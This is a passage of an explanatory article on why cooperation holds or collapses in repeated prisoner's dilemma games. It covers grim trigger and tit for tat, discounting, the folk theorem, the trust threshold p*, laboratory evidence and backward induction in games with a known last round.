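# Why cooperation can collapse in repeated games, and how norms, contracts and laws sustain it

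## The prisoner's dilemma and its repetition

In a repeated game, the same people face the same choice again and again and can remember what happened before. Game theorists, economists and philosophers use repeated games to study why people return favours and keep their word when nobody forces them to, and why such cooperation sometimes fails. They are most interested in cases where each person gains by cheating on any single occasion, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

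The Scottish philosopher David Hume described the problem long before game theory existed, in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Two neighbours have corn that ripens a day apart, and both would benefit from working together on both days. But neither has any kindness for the other, and each knows it. So each leaves the other to labour alone, and "both of us lose our harvests for want of mutual confidence and security."

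Neither farmer has made a mistake. If the farmer with the late corn helped her neighbour today, his harvest would be in by tomorrow. Helping her would then mean a day of hard work, and, as Vanderschraaf (2007) explains in *Covenants and reputations*, he would have nothing more to gain from her, so he would not come. She can work this out today because she knows what he wants and can put herself in his place. She therefore stays at home, and neither farmer gets help.

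### Four payoffs, and then two

Game theorists usually study a version of this problem in which both sides choose at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play such a game one hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story that gave the game its name. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each of them freedom if he confesses and the other stays silent. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, but if both confess, they fare worse than if both had stayed silent.

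Two players, Ann and Ben, each choose to "cooperate" or "cheat" ("defect" in the literature). The table gives Ann's payoffs; Ben's are the same with the roles reversed.

| Ann | Ben | Ann's payoff | Usual name | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheats | cooperates | 5 | T, temptation | 1 + g = 2 |
| cooperates | cooperates | 3 | R, reward | 1 |
| cheats | cheats | 1 | P, punishment | 0 |
| cooperates | cheats | 0 | S, sucker's payoff | −ℓ = −0.5 |

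If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 5 by cheating and 3 by cooperating. If Ben cheats, she gets 1 by cheating and 0 by cooperating. Cheating is better in both cases, so she doesn't need to guess what he will do. Ben's position is the same, so they both cheat and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns at cheating would also be worse than cooperating, since 5 in one round and 0 in the next average 2.5.

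Cooperation still fails when the players move one after the other, as Hume's farmers do. If the late farmer helps, her neighbour chooses between 3 and 5 and takes the 5, which leaves her with 0. If she stays at home, he chooses between 0 and 1 and takes the 1, which leaves her with 1 as well. She compares 0 with 1 and stays at home.

The last column of the table holds the same game in different units. Subtracting one amount from every payoff, and then dividing them all by one positive number, changes nobody's preferences, much as a switch from Fahrenheit to Celsius leaves the warmer day warmer. Here the amount to subtract is P, which is 1, and the number to divide by is R − P, which is 2. Mutual cheating is now worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1. Two numbers then describe the whole game:

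- the gain from cheating a cooperator, g = (T − R)/(R − P) = 2/2 = 1;
- the loss from being cheated, ℓ = (P − S)/(R − P) = 1/2 = 0.5.

Using g and ℓ separates two motives for cheating. A large g makes cheating tempting to a player who is sure the other will cooperate, while a large ℓ makes cooperating dangerous for a player who isn't sure. It also makes experiments with quite different payoffs comparable. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) used g and ℓ to pool 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from fifteen papers. They found that people cooperate less on the first move when either g or ℓ is higher.

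The rescaling would mislead if people responded to the size of the numbers themselves. Dal Bó and Fréchette checked this by adding each experiment's original scale to their statistical analysis, and it made no significant difference. They also cite an experiment by Kagel and Schley, who used a game with g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5 and found that people cooperated about as much when the payoffs were in cents as when they were in dollars.

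### What repetition adds

Ann's move can affect how Ben treats her later only if they meet again, since his next move can then depend on her last one. Hume saw that this can give people a reason to cooperate. A farmer who will want help next year has a reason to repay this year's help, even if he grows no fonder of his neighbour, because he foresees what he would lose by refusing. Hume thought that someone who makes a promise risks the same loss, accepting "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he breaks it.

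A *strategy* in a repeated game is a complete plan: it names a move for the first round and a move for every history that could come after it. Even short games have a great many. With two rounds, a player must plan for five situations (the start, and each of the four ways the first round can go), which makes 32 strategies. With three rounds there are 21 situations and more than two million strategies. So theorists lean on a few simple ones. The plainest is to cheat always. Another is *grim trigger*: cooperate until anyone cheats, then cheat forever. *Tit for tat* is milder: cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move. Suppose that Ben cheats in the third round and only then:

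| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | cooperates | cooperates | cheats | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| Ann, on grim trigger | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cheats | cheats | cheats |
| Ann, on tit for tat | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cheats | cooperates | cooperates |

Tit for tat became famous through two tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the early 1980s, in which people submitted computer programs to play the repeated game. It won both, and the 63 entrants in the second all knew how the first had gone. These wins don't make it the best strategy, because how well any strategy does depends on the strategies it plays against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that tit for tat came fourteenth out of fifty in a tournament two decades later that was closely modelled on Axelrod's.

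A threat about the future matters more when players give more weight to future payoffs. The *discount factor*, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to this one. The round after that has weight δ², and so on. If δ is 0.9, a steady payoff of 3 per round is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30.

A δ of 0.9 can mean two things. Ann may be impatient or able to earn interest, so a payoff next round is worth only 90 percent of the same payoff now. Or she may value all rounds equally, but the game has a 10 percent chance of stopping after each round, so it lasts ten rounds on average. The algebra is the same either way, as John Nash pointed out in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment. Both can also apply at once. If Ann values a payoff next round at 95 percent of the same payoff now, and there is a 95 percent chance of another round, δ is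 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.9.

People may respond differently to discounted payoffs and a random ending, even though the two are algebraically equivalent. Laboratory experiments normally use a random ending, which ties the discount factor to the expected length of the game. Fréchette and Yuksel (2025), in *Infinitely repeated games in the laboratory*, compared this design with three others that let the discount factor and expected length vary separately.

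The *horizon* is the number of rounds ahead. It is fixed when both players know that number, say H = 10. It is open-ended when there is always some chance of another round, so neither player ever knows that the current round is the last. The literature calls open-ended games "infinitely repeated", although they do end. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó ran both kinds of game and found that people cooperated significantly more when the ending was random. With a 75 percent chance of continuing, they cooperated about four times as often as in games played once. But the survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette also reports an experiment in which an open-ended horizon did not raise contributions to a common fund.

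### When a plan is an equilibrium

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If Ann and Ben both always cheat, each earns 1 in every round. If Ann cooperates in round four instead, she gets 0 in that round and gains nothing later, because Ben will cheat whatever she does. So mutual cheating is an equilibrium, however long the game lasts.

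With an open-ended horizon, constant cheating need not be the only equilibrium. If both play grim trigger, they earn 3 in every round. If Ann cheats in round four, her payoffs are 3, 3, 3, 5, 1, 1, 1 and so on. She gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round. When δ is high enough, the later losses outweigh the gain, so mutual grim trigger is also an equilibrium. The same game can therefore support steady cooperation or steady cheating, and the definition of equilibrium does not determine which occurs.

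A weakness of Nash equilibrium is that it can rest on a threat that the player who made it would not want to carry out, as long as the threat deters. *Subgame-perfect equilibrium* rules out such threats by requiring the strategies to be best replies to each other after any history of play, including histories that would not occur if the players followed those strategies.

Tit for tat generally fails this test. Suppose δ is 0.9, both players use tit for tat, and Ben cheats once. Under tit for tat, Ann cheats in the next round, while Ben copies her last move and goes back to cooperating. From then on they take turns cheating, so Ann gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, a discounted total of about 26.3. If she ignores Ben's cheating and cooperates, she gets 3 in every round, a total of 30. She therefore would not want to carry out the threat to punish him.

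Grim trigger passes at the same δ. After a cheat, both players plan to cheat forever, and the best reply to someone who will always cheat is to cheat. The punishment is credible because neither player can gain by being the first to stop. This also makes the rule dangerous, since a single cheat ends cooperation permanently.

### What it means for cooperation to collapse

Cooperation collapses when two people who could go on earning 3 each settle into a worse outcome, usually 1 each, and either stay there or take a long time to recover. A single act of cheating is not a collapse. Collapse happens in three ways, which have different causes.

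Sometimes cooperation never starts, because both players cheat from the first round and each earns 1 every round. This happens to Hume's farmers, since neither ever does the first favour. The future may be too short, or count for too little, for any cooperative plan to be an equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that in such games people cooperate less as they gain experience, until hardly anyone does.

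But cooperation can also fail to start where it would be an equilibrium, because each side doubts the other. In their later survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette describe a game with a 75 percent chance of continuing, the same gain from cheating as in the table above (g = 1), and a loss of 8 instead of 0.5 from being cheated. That chance of continuing was high enough to support cooperation, but very few people cooperated, because they would have lost too much if the other player had cheated.

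Cooperation can start well and unravel from the end, but only when both players know which round is last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, because nothing follows it. Once both expect cheating there, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either. Carried all the way back, this argument, known as backward induction, predicts cheating from the first move. Real players seldom take it that far. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in long games of fixed length they behave much as they would in an open-ended game until the final few rounds. Typically, each player scores 3 a round for most of the game, then 1 a round in the last few.

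Cooperation sometimes also breaks down in the middle of a game, with no end in sight, after an accident or a suspicion. Suppose Ann and Ben both use tit for tat and Ben cheats by mistake. They fall into the alternation described above and average 2.5 each, until another mistake either restores cooperation or leads to mutual cheating. If each move has even a small fixed chance of going wrong, all four outcomes become equally common over a long enough game, and the average payoff falls to (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25. Under grim trigger, a single mistake permanently lowers both players' average payoffs to about 1.

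A mistaken suspicion can do the same damage as a slip. If Ann wrongly believes that Ben is about to cheat, she expects to get 1 by cheating and 0 by cooperating, so she cheats too. Vanderschraaf, borrowing a term from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, distinguishes offensive violations, in which someone cheats a partner who is keeping the agreement, from defensive violations, in which someone breaks an agreement they cannot expect the other to keep. Hobbes and Hume condemned offensive violations but excused defensive ones. Ben, however, sees only that Ann cheated, not why. He cooperated and got 0, so if he is playing grim trigger, he will never cooperate with her again.

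## How much future is enough, and why trust is still needed

No threat in the prisoner's dilemma is harsher than grim trigger, because a player whose partner always cheats can still get 1 a round by cheating too. So if grim trigger can't keep Ann and Ben cooperating in every round, no other threat can. This makes grim trigger the natural strategy for working out how much the future has to matter.

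### The patience condition

Suppose Ben plays grim trigger and Ann knows it. If she always cooperates, she gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If she cheats now, she gets T once. Ben then cheats forever, her best reply is to cheat as well, and she gets P in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

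δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = g/(1 + g).

With the payoffs 5, 3 and 1, the condition is δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. At exactly 1/2, Ann gets 6 whether she cooperates or cheats. If another round is more likely than not, and she doesn't discount the future for any other reason, she should cooperate. The chance of another round never changes, so she has no reason to cooperate for a while and then cheat.

Milder punishments require more patience. Against tit for tat, Ann could cheat in every other round and collect 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. At δ = 1/2 that is worth about 6.7, which beats the 6 she gets by cooperating. Tit for tat deters her only if δ is at least 2/3.

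The same condition can be written as a comparison between today and all later rounds:

T − R ≤ δ(R − P)/(1 − δ).

The left side is what Ann gains by cheating today. The right side is what the relationship is worth to her from tomorrow on, beyond what she would get without it. At δ = 0.9 the relationship is worth 18 and cheating normally gains her 2, so she cooperates. But suppose that one day cheating would get her 25 instead of 5. She would gain 22 and lose 18, so she would cheat, even though she is as patient as ever and Ben has done nothing wrong. If both can foresee such a day, they would do better to agree beforehand not to rely on each other that day and to resume cooperating afterwards.

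Cooperation can also break down when the temptation to cheat is no greater than usual, because the relationship has lost value. If Ann learns that Ben may move away, and the chance of another round falls from 90 to 40 percent, future cooperation is worth only about 1.3 to her, less than the usual gain of 2 from cheating. Better alternatives have the same effect. At δ = 0.6, future cooperation is worth 3, which is enough to prevent cheating. But if both find other ways to earn a living, and can get 2 a round without each other's help instead of 1, future cooperation is worth only 1.5 and both will cheat.

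### What the folk theorem leaves open

Patient players can sustain other outcomes besides steady cooperation. The general result is called the *folk theorem* because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. James Friedman proved a version in 1971. It covers any average payoffs that the players could achieve together and that give each of them more than an equilibrium of the single encounter would. If the players are patient enough, the repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with those payoffs. The players behave as agreed until someone deviates, and from then on they play the equilibrium of the single encounter. In the prisoner's dilemma, this strategy is grim trigger if the agreement is to cooperate in every round.

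Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended the result to harsher punishments. They required only that each player get more than their *minimax* payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In many games this is lower than the player's payoff in any equilibrium of the single encounter, and holding someone to it also hurts the punishers, so they need a reason to go through with it. For two players, the solution was a punishment of fixed length that both must carry out before they return to the agreement, and that restarts if either one shirks. With three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin needed an extra condition that makes it possible to reward those who have done the punishing.

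In the prisoner's dilemma the minimax payoff is P, the payoff from mutual cheating, so both versions cover the same outcomes. There are many such outcomes, and some are unfair. Suppose Ann cooperates in every round while Ben cheats in every third. She averages 2 and he averages about 3.7. Both get more than the 1 they would get from mutual cheating, so if they are patient enough, the threat of permanent cheating can sustain this arrangement too. The set of equilibria can also grow abruptly as δ rises. Fudenberg and Maskin give a prisoner's dilemma in which constant cheating is the only equilibrium when δ is below 1/2, but many others appear as soon as δ reaches 1/2.

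The folk theorem does not determine which of these equilibria people will play, and permanent cheating is still one of them, however close δ is to 1. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey quotes the economist Jean Tirole, who called the abundance of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches", and Fudenberg and Maskin themselves, who later remarked that the theory "does not make sharp predictions". *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that how people play the repeated game is a question for experiments.

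### Would the victim carry out the threat?

Even a subgame-perfect punishment may not deter cheating if the players can renegotiate. Suppose Ben has cheated. Under grim trigger, he and Ann will now get 1 each per round forever, when they could each get 3. If they can talk, both would gain by agreeing to forget the cheating and cooperate again. But if Ben can foresee that agreement, the threat no longer deters him, and he may as well cheat. Subgame perfection doesn't rule this out, because it requires only that neither player would gain by abandoning the punishment alone, and here they gain by abandoning it together.

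Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin took up this problem, known as *renegotiation*, in 1989. The answer is to choose a punishment that the victim would not want to cancel. Suppose a player who cheats must do penance. If Ben has cheated, he cooperates for one round while Ann cheats, and then both go back to cooperating. Ann gets 5 in that round instead of 3, so she has no reason to agree if Ben asks her to skip the punishment.

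Ben must also be willing to go along with it. In the running example this takes two checks:

- Cheating must not pay. He gains 2 now and loses 3 next round, when he gets 0 instead of 3. So he needs 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3.
- Once he has cheated, he must prefer penance to refusing it. If he refuses, he gets 1 instead of 0 today but owes the same penance tomorrow, which costs him 3 then. So he needs 3δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/3.

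A single round of penance therefore works when δ is at least 2/3. At δ = 0.6, one round is too little to deter him, but two are enough. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's laboratory games, wherever cooperation is an equilibrium, it can still be sustained despite the objection under most definitions of renegotiation. The objection is, however, a reason to doubt that sensible partners would follow grim trigger after a quarrel.

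### How much trust a game requires

The patience condition contains T, R and P but not S, the payoff from being cheated, because it assumes that Ann knows Ben's plan. If she is certain that he plays grim trigger, she will never be cheated while cooperating, so the size of S doesn't matter. Usually she isn't certain. Ben may plan to always cheat, and then she loses by cooperating.

Here, Ann trusts Ben if she acts on the belief that he will cooperate when she would lose by being wrong. The amount of trust a game requires, p*, is the lowest probability of Ben cooperating at which Ann does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting. If p* is high, Ann must be very confident in Ben before cooperation is worth the risk.

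To calculate it, suppose that Ben plays either grim trigger, with probability p, or always cheats. Ann chooses between the same two plans. At δ = 0.75 her total payoffs are:

| | Ben plays grim trigger | Ben always cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays grim trigger | 12 | 3 |
| Ann always cheats | 8 | 4 |

By playing grim trigger, she gains 4 if Ben does the same and loses 1 if he doesn't. If p is the probability that he does, the risk is worth taking when 4p ≥ 1 − p, or p ≥ 0.2. So even if she thinks there is an 80% chance that Ben will cheat her, she has no reason to cheat first.

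For the general formula it is easier to use the rescaled payoffs. Grim trigger gives Ann 1/(1 − δ) if Ben plays it too and −ℓ if he always cheats. Always cheating gives her 1 + g against grim trigger and 0 against always cheating. So grim trigger is at least as good when

p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)ℓ ≥ p(1 + g).

Solving for p gives the least belief that will do:

p* = ℓ/(δ/(1 − δ) − g + ℓ).

The formula applies when δ is at least g/(1 + g). Below that, cheating is better whatever Ann believes, and researchers set p* to 1. In the running example, with g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, it gives these values:

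| δ | Ann's gain from grim trigger if Ben plays it too | Her loss if he always cheats | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 1 | about 0.06 |

Ann risks the same amount in every row, because if Ben always cheats, she finds out after one round and stops cooperating. A longer future raises only what she can gain. At δ = 0.5 cooperation is already an equilibrium, but Ann would try it only if she had no doubt about Ben. At δ = 0.6 it becomes the safer choice, in the sense that it does at least as well as cheating when Ben is equally likely to do either. Game theorists call such a choice *risk dominant*, a term from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. Setting p* to 1/2 in the formula gives the general condition, δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ). Here the threshold is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6.

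The loss from being cheated, ℓ, affects p* but not the patience condition. In the game mentioned earlier in which hardly anyone cooperated, δ was 0.75 and g was 1, as in the example above, but ℓ was 8. The larger loss raises p* from 0.2 to 0.8.

Ann has more than two possible plans. She could, for example, cheat first and then copy Ben's previous move in each round. Considering only two plans does less harm than one might expect. Tit for tat gives the same p* as grim trigger, since the two lead to the same moves against each other and against someone who always cheats. People also seem to use few other strategies. Dal Bó and Fréchette collected estimates of the strategies people used in 17 versions of the game. In 15 of them, always cheating, grim trigger and tit for tat together accounted for more than half of the strategies used.

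### Trust and assurance

Ann might also cooperate because a court would fine any cheat. Suppose the fine is 2.5 in every round. If Ben cooperates, cheating now yields Ann 2.5 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. If Ben cheats, cheating yields her −1.5, which is less than the 0 from cooperating. As long as she believes the court will impose the fine, Ann should cooperate whatever she expects Ben to do. She has *assurance*, meaning confidence that rests on a penalty somebody will enforce.

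Even a long future doesn't remove the need for trust. At δ = 0.9 Ann needs only a 6 percent chance that Ben will cooperate, and at 0.99 about half a percent, but the threshold p* stays above zero as long as she loses something by being cheated. If she is sure that he will always cheat, she should cheat too, however long they keep meeting.

### What people do when the end is open

Dal Bó and Fréchette tested in a 2011 experiment whether people learn to cooperate once the future is long enough. They recruited 266 undergraduates at New York University. A computer paired the students anonymously, ended each game at random, and then assigned new partners. Each student played between 23 and 77 repeated games. The payoffs were 50 for cheating a cooperator, 25 for mutual cheating and 12 for being cheated. The reward for mutual cooperation, R, was 32, 40 or 48, and the chance of another round was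 1/2 or 3/4. Each student played with only one of the six combinations of R and the chance of another round.

| Chance of another round | R | Least δ for cooperation to be an equilibrium | p* | Cooperated in round one of the first game | Cooperated in round one, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 0.72 | 1 | 34% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 54% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 57% | 39% |
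| 3/4 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 34% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 37% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 57% | 85% |

The students paid little attention to the chance of another round in their first game, but a lot with practice. Over all games, cooperation rose as p* fell, except that people cooperated slightly more at a p* of 0.81 than at 0.72. The patience condition predicts cooperation less well. When R = 48 and the chance of another round is 1/2, that chance exceeds the required minimum by 0.42. When R = 40 and the chance is 3/4, it exceeds the minimum by only 0.35. Yet people cooperated just 39 percent of the time in the game with R = 48, which requires more trust, and 61 percent of the time in the game with R = 40.

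The groups diverged with practice. In games where cooperation was an equilibrium but p* was above one half, average first-round cooperation fell from 31 percent early in the session to 22 percent after more than a hundred rounds of play. Where p* was below one half, it rose from 47 to 71 percent. But in three of the nine sessions with a p* below one half, fewer people cooperated in the last game than in the first, so even favourable conditions didn't guarantee that a group would come to cooperate.

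The data that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled in their survey confirm the pattern on a much larger scale. By the seventh game, people opened with cooperation 14 percent of the time where it was not an equilibrium, 49 percent where it was, and 56 percent where it was also risk dominant. Rates varied widely even among games where cooperation was risk dominant. With an expected length of eight rounds and g and ℓ both equal to a third, 86 percent cooperated at the start. With the same length but g = 0.5 and ℓ = 3.5, only about a third did. By the formula, p* was about 0.05 in the first game and 0.35 in the second. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation becomes common only where it is worth trying even for someone who doubts the other player a good deal.

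The survey also explains why the earliest experiments, from the 1970s and 1980s, found that the prospect of future rounds had so little effect on cooperation. Participants in those studies played only one repeated game under each set of conditions. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that, with the payoffs used in one of those studies, raising the chance of another round from about 10 to about 90 percent would increase cooperation by 13 percentage points in people's first game and by 61 points in their fifteenth.

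### What people believe about each other

If p* matters because people are unsure of each other, those who cooperate should be the ones who expect cooperation. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked players what they expected. In the open-ended part of their experiment, 140 people played a game with g = 1, ℓ of about 1.4 and a 7/8 chance of another round. They played the first four repeated games without questions, so that the questions wouldn't shape how they approached the game. After that, they stated in every round how likely they thought it was that the other player had just cooperated, and could earn money for accuracy.

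About 80 percent of players cooperated in the first round, but Aoyagi and colleagues found that even in the late games, players' average estimate for that round was 11 percentage points too low. By the third round the gap had almost vanished. Of the players who put the chance of cooperation above one half, 94 percent cooperated, compared with 39 percent of those who put it below one half. By the formula, p* is only about 0.19 in this game, so players on average still expected far more cooperation than was needed to make cooperating worthwhile.

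Some people did not cooperate because players' beliefs about each other differed widely and persistently. Players who always cheated seemed to believe that everyone else always cheated too. Aoyagi and colleagues point out that experience does little to correct such mistakes, because players seldom encounter situations that would reveal another player's strategy. Someone who cheats from the first round, for example, never sees how long a partner would have kept cooperating.

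Experience does matter, though. In the pooled data, a person whose last partner had opened with cooperation was 12 percentage points more likely to open with it in the next game, even though the next partner was usually someone else. In *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) had 394 students at Purdue University play 25 repeated games by choosing from a list of ten strategies. In the first and last games, they asked the students how often they thought others chose each strategy. In the first game, 187 students believed that all ten were roughly equally popular. By the last game, only 113 did. Nearly half of the students began with little idea of what others would do, so a few cooperative or uncooperative early partners may determine whether such students go on to cooperate.

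### When no trust is needed

None of these experiments can distinguish a lack of trust from a failure to understand the game. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) separated the two by replacing the partner with a computer program and telling participants that it would play grim trigger, so they knew exactly how it would respond. The payoffs gave g = 1, so cooperation was worthwhile when δ was at least 0.5, as in the running example.

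Duffy and colleagues had each participant play 24 repeated games against a computer program, with six different chances of another round, from 0.1 to 0.7. Participants first had to pass a quiz on the rules. Before each choice, the screen showed the program's next move, so they didn't have to guess it. The right plan was to cooperate throughout in the eight games where the chance of another round was above one half and to cheat throughout in the other sixteen. The researchers tested 100 university students and 149 online workers, and later added a group of students who faced longer games.

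Among the 100 students, who played against a program, first-round cooperation rose from 10 percent when the chance of another round was 0.1 to 76 percent when it was 0.7. Using estimates from Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, Duffy and colleagues calculated that students playing each other would go from 16 to 63 percent over the same range, even after 25 games of practice. This suggests that uncertainty about the partner makes people cooperate less when another round is likely. The comparison is an imperfect measure of trust because it involves different people in different laboratories, and because playing a program also removes any wish to be kind to one's partner.

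But a quarter of the students still cheated at the start of the longest games, when they had no reason to doubt their partner. Only 1 to 3 percent of each group made the right choice every time. Between 40 and 54 percent cooperated at least once after cheating in the same game, which could only lose them money because the program never cooperated again once a player had cheated. People who scored higher on a short test of careful reasoning made this mistake less often. *Cooperation to the Fullest Extent Possible?* reports a similar result from a game in which cooperating was no riskier than cheating for a player unsure of the partner's strategy. People still cooperated less than half the time. So p* is a good guide to where cooperation will be common, but a lack of trust can't be the only reason cooperation is rare elsewhere.

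Players may have made some of the errors simply because the errors cost them little money. In June 2026, Andres registered an experiment to test this (*Optimization Incentives, Learning, and Strategy Selection in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas*). The design varies how much money a poor strategy costs while keeping the strategic situation the same.

Duffy and colleagues also found an unexpected mistake. Many people cooperated for a few rounds and then cheated, apparently trying to take the 120 points just before the game ended. The chance of another round was always the same, so they had no basis for guessing which round would be the last. People made this mistake more often as they gained experience, and those with higher scores on the reasoning test seemed, if anything, more inclined to make it.

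## A known last round and the backward induction argument

Suppose Ann and Ben play three rounds with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and both know that the third round is the last. Neither can reward or punish the other after it, so they play it as they would a single encounter. Both cheat and get 1 each, whatever happened in the first two rounds.

In round two, both can foresee this. Round three will bring each of them 1 whatever they do now, so they can add 1 to every payoff in the current round. In round one, they can add 2.

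| Ann's total from this round on | She cheats, Ben cooperates | Both cooperate | Both cheat | She cooperates, Ben cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Round 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Round 1 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Adding the same amount to every payoff does not change the comparison between cheating and cooperating, so both players cheat in all three rounds. They end up with 3 each, when they could have had 9 each.

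The same reasoning works for any fixed number of rounds, H. Suppose both players will cheat in the last k rounds whatever has happened before. Those rounds bring each player k points, which adds the same constant to every payoff in the round just before, so both cheat in that round too. Repeating this step back to round one shows that both cheat in every round. Each player gets H points instead of the 3H that cooperation would bring, so a hundred rounds bring 100 points instead of 300. Discounting makes the constant smaller but doesn't change the argument. Grim trigger is an equilibrium in a game that lasts ten rounds on average, but not in one that lasts exactly ten, because each player would rather cheat in round ten.

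The argument has four premises:

- Both players know which round is last, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Game theorists call this *common knowledge*.
- The stage game has only one equilibrium, so the players can end the game in only one way.
- Each player chooses rationally in every round, including rounds that follow somebody's mistake.
- Each player goes on believing this of the other, even after a move that no rational player should have made.

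### The chain store and the centipede

The economist Reinhard Selten applied the same logic to a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In each town, one local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The rivals decide in turn, and each knows what happened in the earlier towns. If a rival enters, the chain can accept the competition or fight it with ruinously low prices.

| Rival | Chain | Rival's payoff | Chain's payoff in that town |
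|---|---|---|---|
| enters | accepts | 2 | 2 |
| enters | fights | 0 | 0 |
| stays out | has nothing to decide | 1 | 5 |

In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter. It gets 2 by accepting entry and 0 by fighting, so it accepts, and the rival, foreseeing this, enters. Fighting in town 19 would therefore not deter the rival in town 20, so the chain has no reason to fight in town 19 either. By the same reasoning for each earlier town, all 20 rivals enter and the chain accepts every time, for a total of 40.

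Selten called this a paradox because he could not believe that sensible people would play this way, even if they understood the argument. A chain that fought the first few rivals would surely scare off many of the others. Rosenthal (1981) wrote in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* that, intuitively, the threat to fight would work at least until late in the game.

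Rosenthal's article also introduced the centipede game, in which two players take turns and either can end the game. Sugden (1991) works through a three-move version in *Rational Choice*. Ann can stop at once, or pay £1 to a bank, which then pays Ben £10. Ben can stop there, or pay £1 so that the bank pays Ann £10. If he pays, Ann can stop, or pay another £1 so that Ben gets another £10.

| How the game ends | Ann | Ben |
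|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at her first move | £0 | £0 |
| Ben stops | −£1 | £10 |
| Ann stops at her second move | £9 | £9 |
| Nobody stops | £8 | £19 |

Ann would stop at her second move, since stopping gives her £9 and continuing gives her £8. Ben can foresee this, so he would stop before then and take £10 instead of £9. Ann can foresee that, so she stops at her first move rather than lose £1. Both get nothing, although they would have got £9 each if each had trusted the other once.

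### What the equilibrium is, and whether players must reach it

Every Nash equilibrium of the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma leads to cheating in every round. The proof is short and requires no assumption about how players respond to unexpected moves. People often confuse this result with the separate claim that rational players must cheat in every round.

Suppose there were a Nash equilibrium in which somebody sometimes cooperates. Take the last round in which this happens, and suppose Ann is the one who cooperates. She would gain at least 1 by cheating in that round instead. Ben can't punish her for it, because he was going to cheat in every later round anyway. So she would gain by changing her plan, which means the plans were not an equilibrium. The mathematician Abraham Neyman notes in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1999) that the result holds even if the players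 can coordinate their moves through random signals.

Subgame perfection therefore doesn't change the outcome here. It only rules out odd plans for situations that never arise. For instance, Ben might cheat in rounds one and two but plan to cooperate in round three if both have cooperated until then. That plan can be part of a Nash equilibrium because Ann can't bring the situation about on her own. Similarly, the first player stops at once in every Nash equilibrium of the centipede game.

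The chain store game, by contrast, has a Nash equilibrium in which the chain plans to fight every rival and they all stay out. Nobody can gain by changing plans alone, because each rival gets 1 by staying out instead of 0 by entering, and the chain earns 100 without having to fight. Trockel (1986) points out in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* that even a single town has a Nash equilibrium of this kind. We can rule it out only by requiring that threats be worth carrying out.

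In the prisoner's dilemma, then, a dispute about surprising moves can only be about whether rational players must reach the equilibrium, not about what it is. In an equilibrium, each player's plan is a best reply to what the other will actually do, but a rational player need only choose a best reply to what she *believes* the other will do. If Ann believes that Ben will play tit for tat for ten rounds, she should cooperate nine times and then cheat, which would earn her 32, compared with 14 for cheating throughout. Her plan is rational even if she is wrong about Ben.

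### Who knows when the game ends

The argument can still work when the players don't know exactly how long the game will last. Suppose Ann and Ben don't know whether they will play 98, 99 or 100 rounds, but it is common knowledge that they will play no more than 100. If they get to round 100, they will cheat, and they can reason backwards from there as before. The argument has no starting point only if no upper limit is common knowledge.

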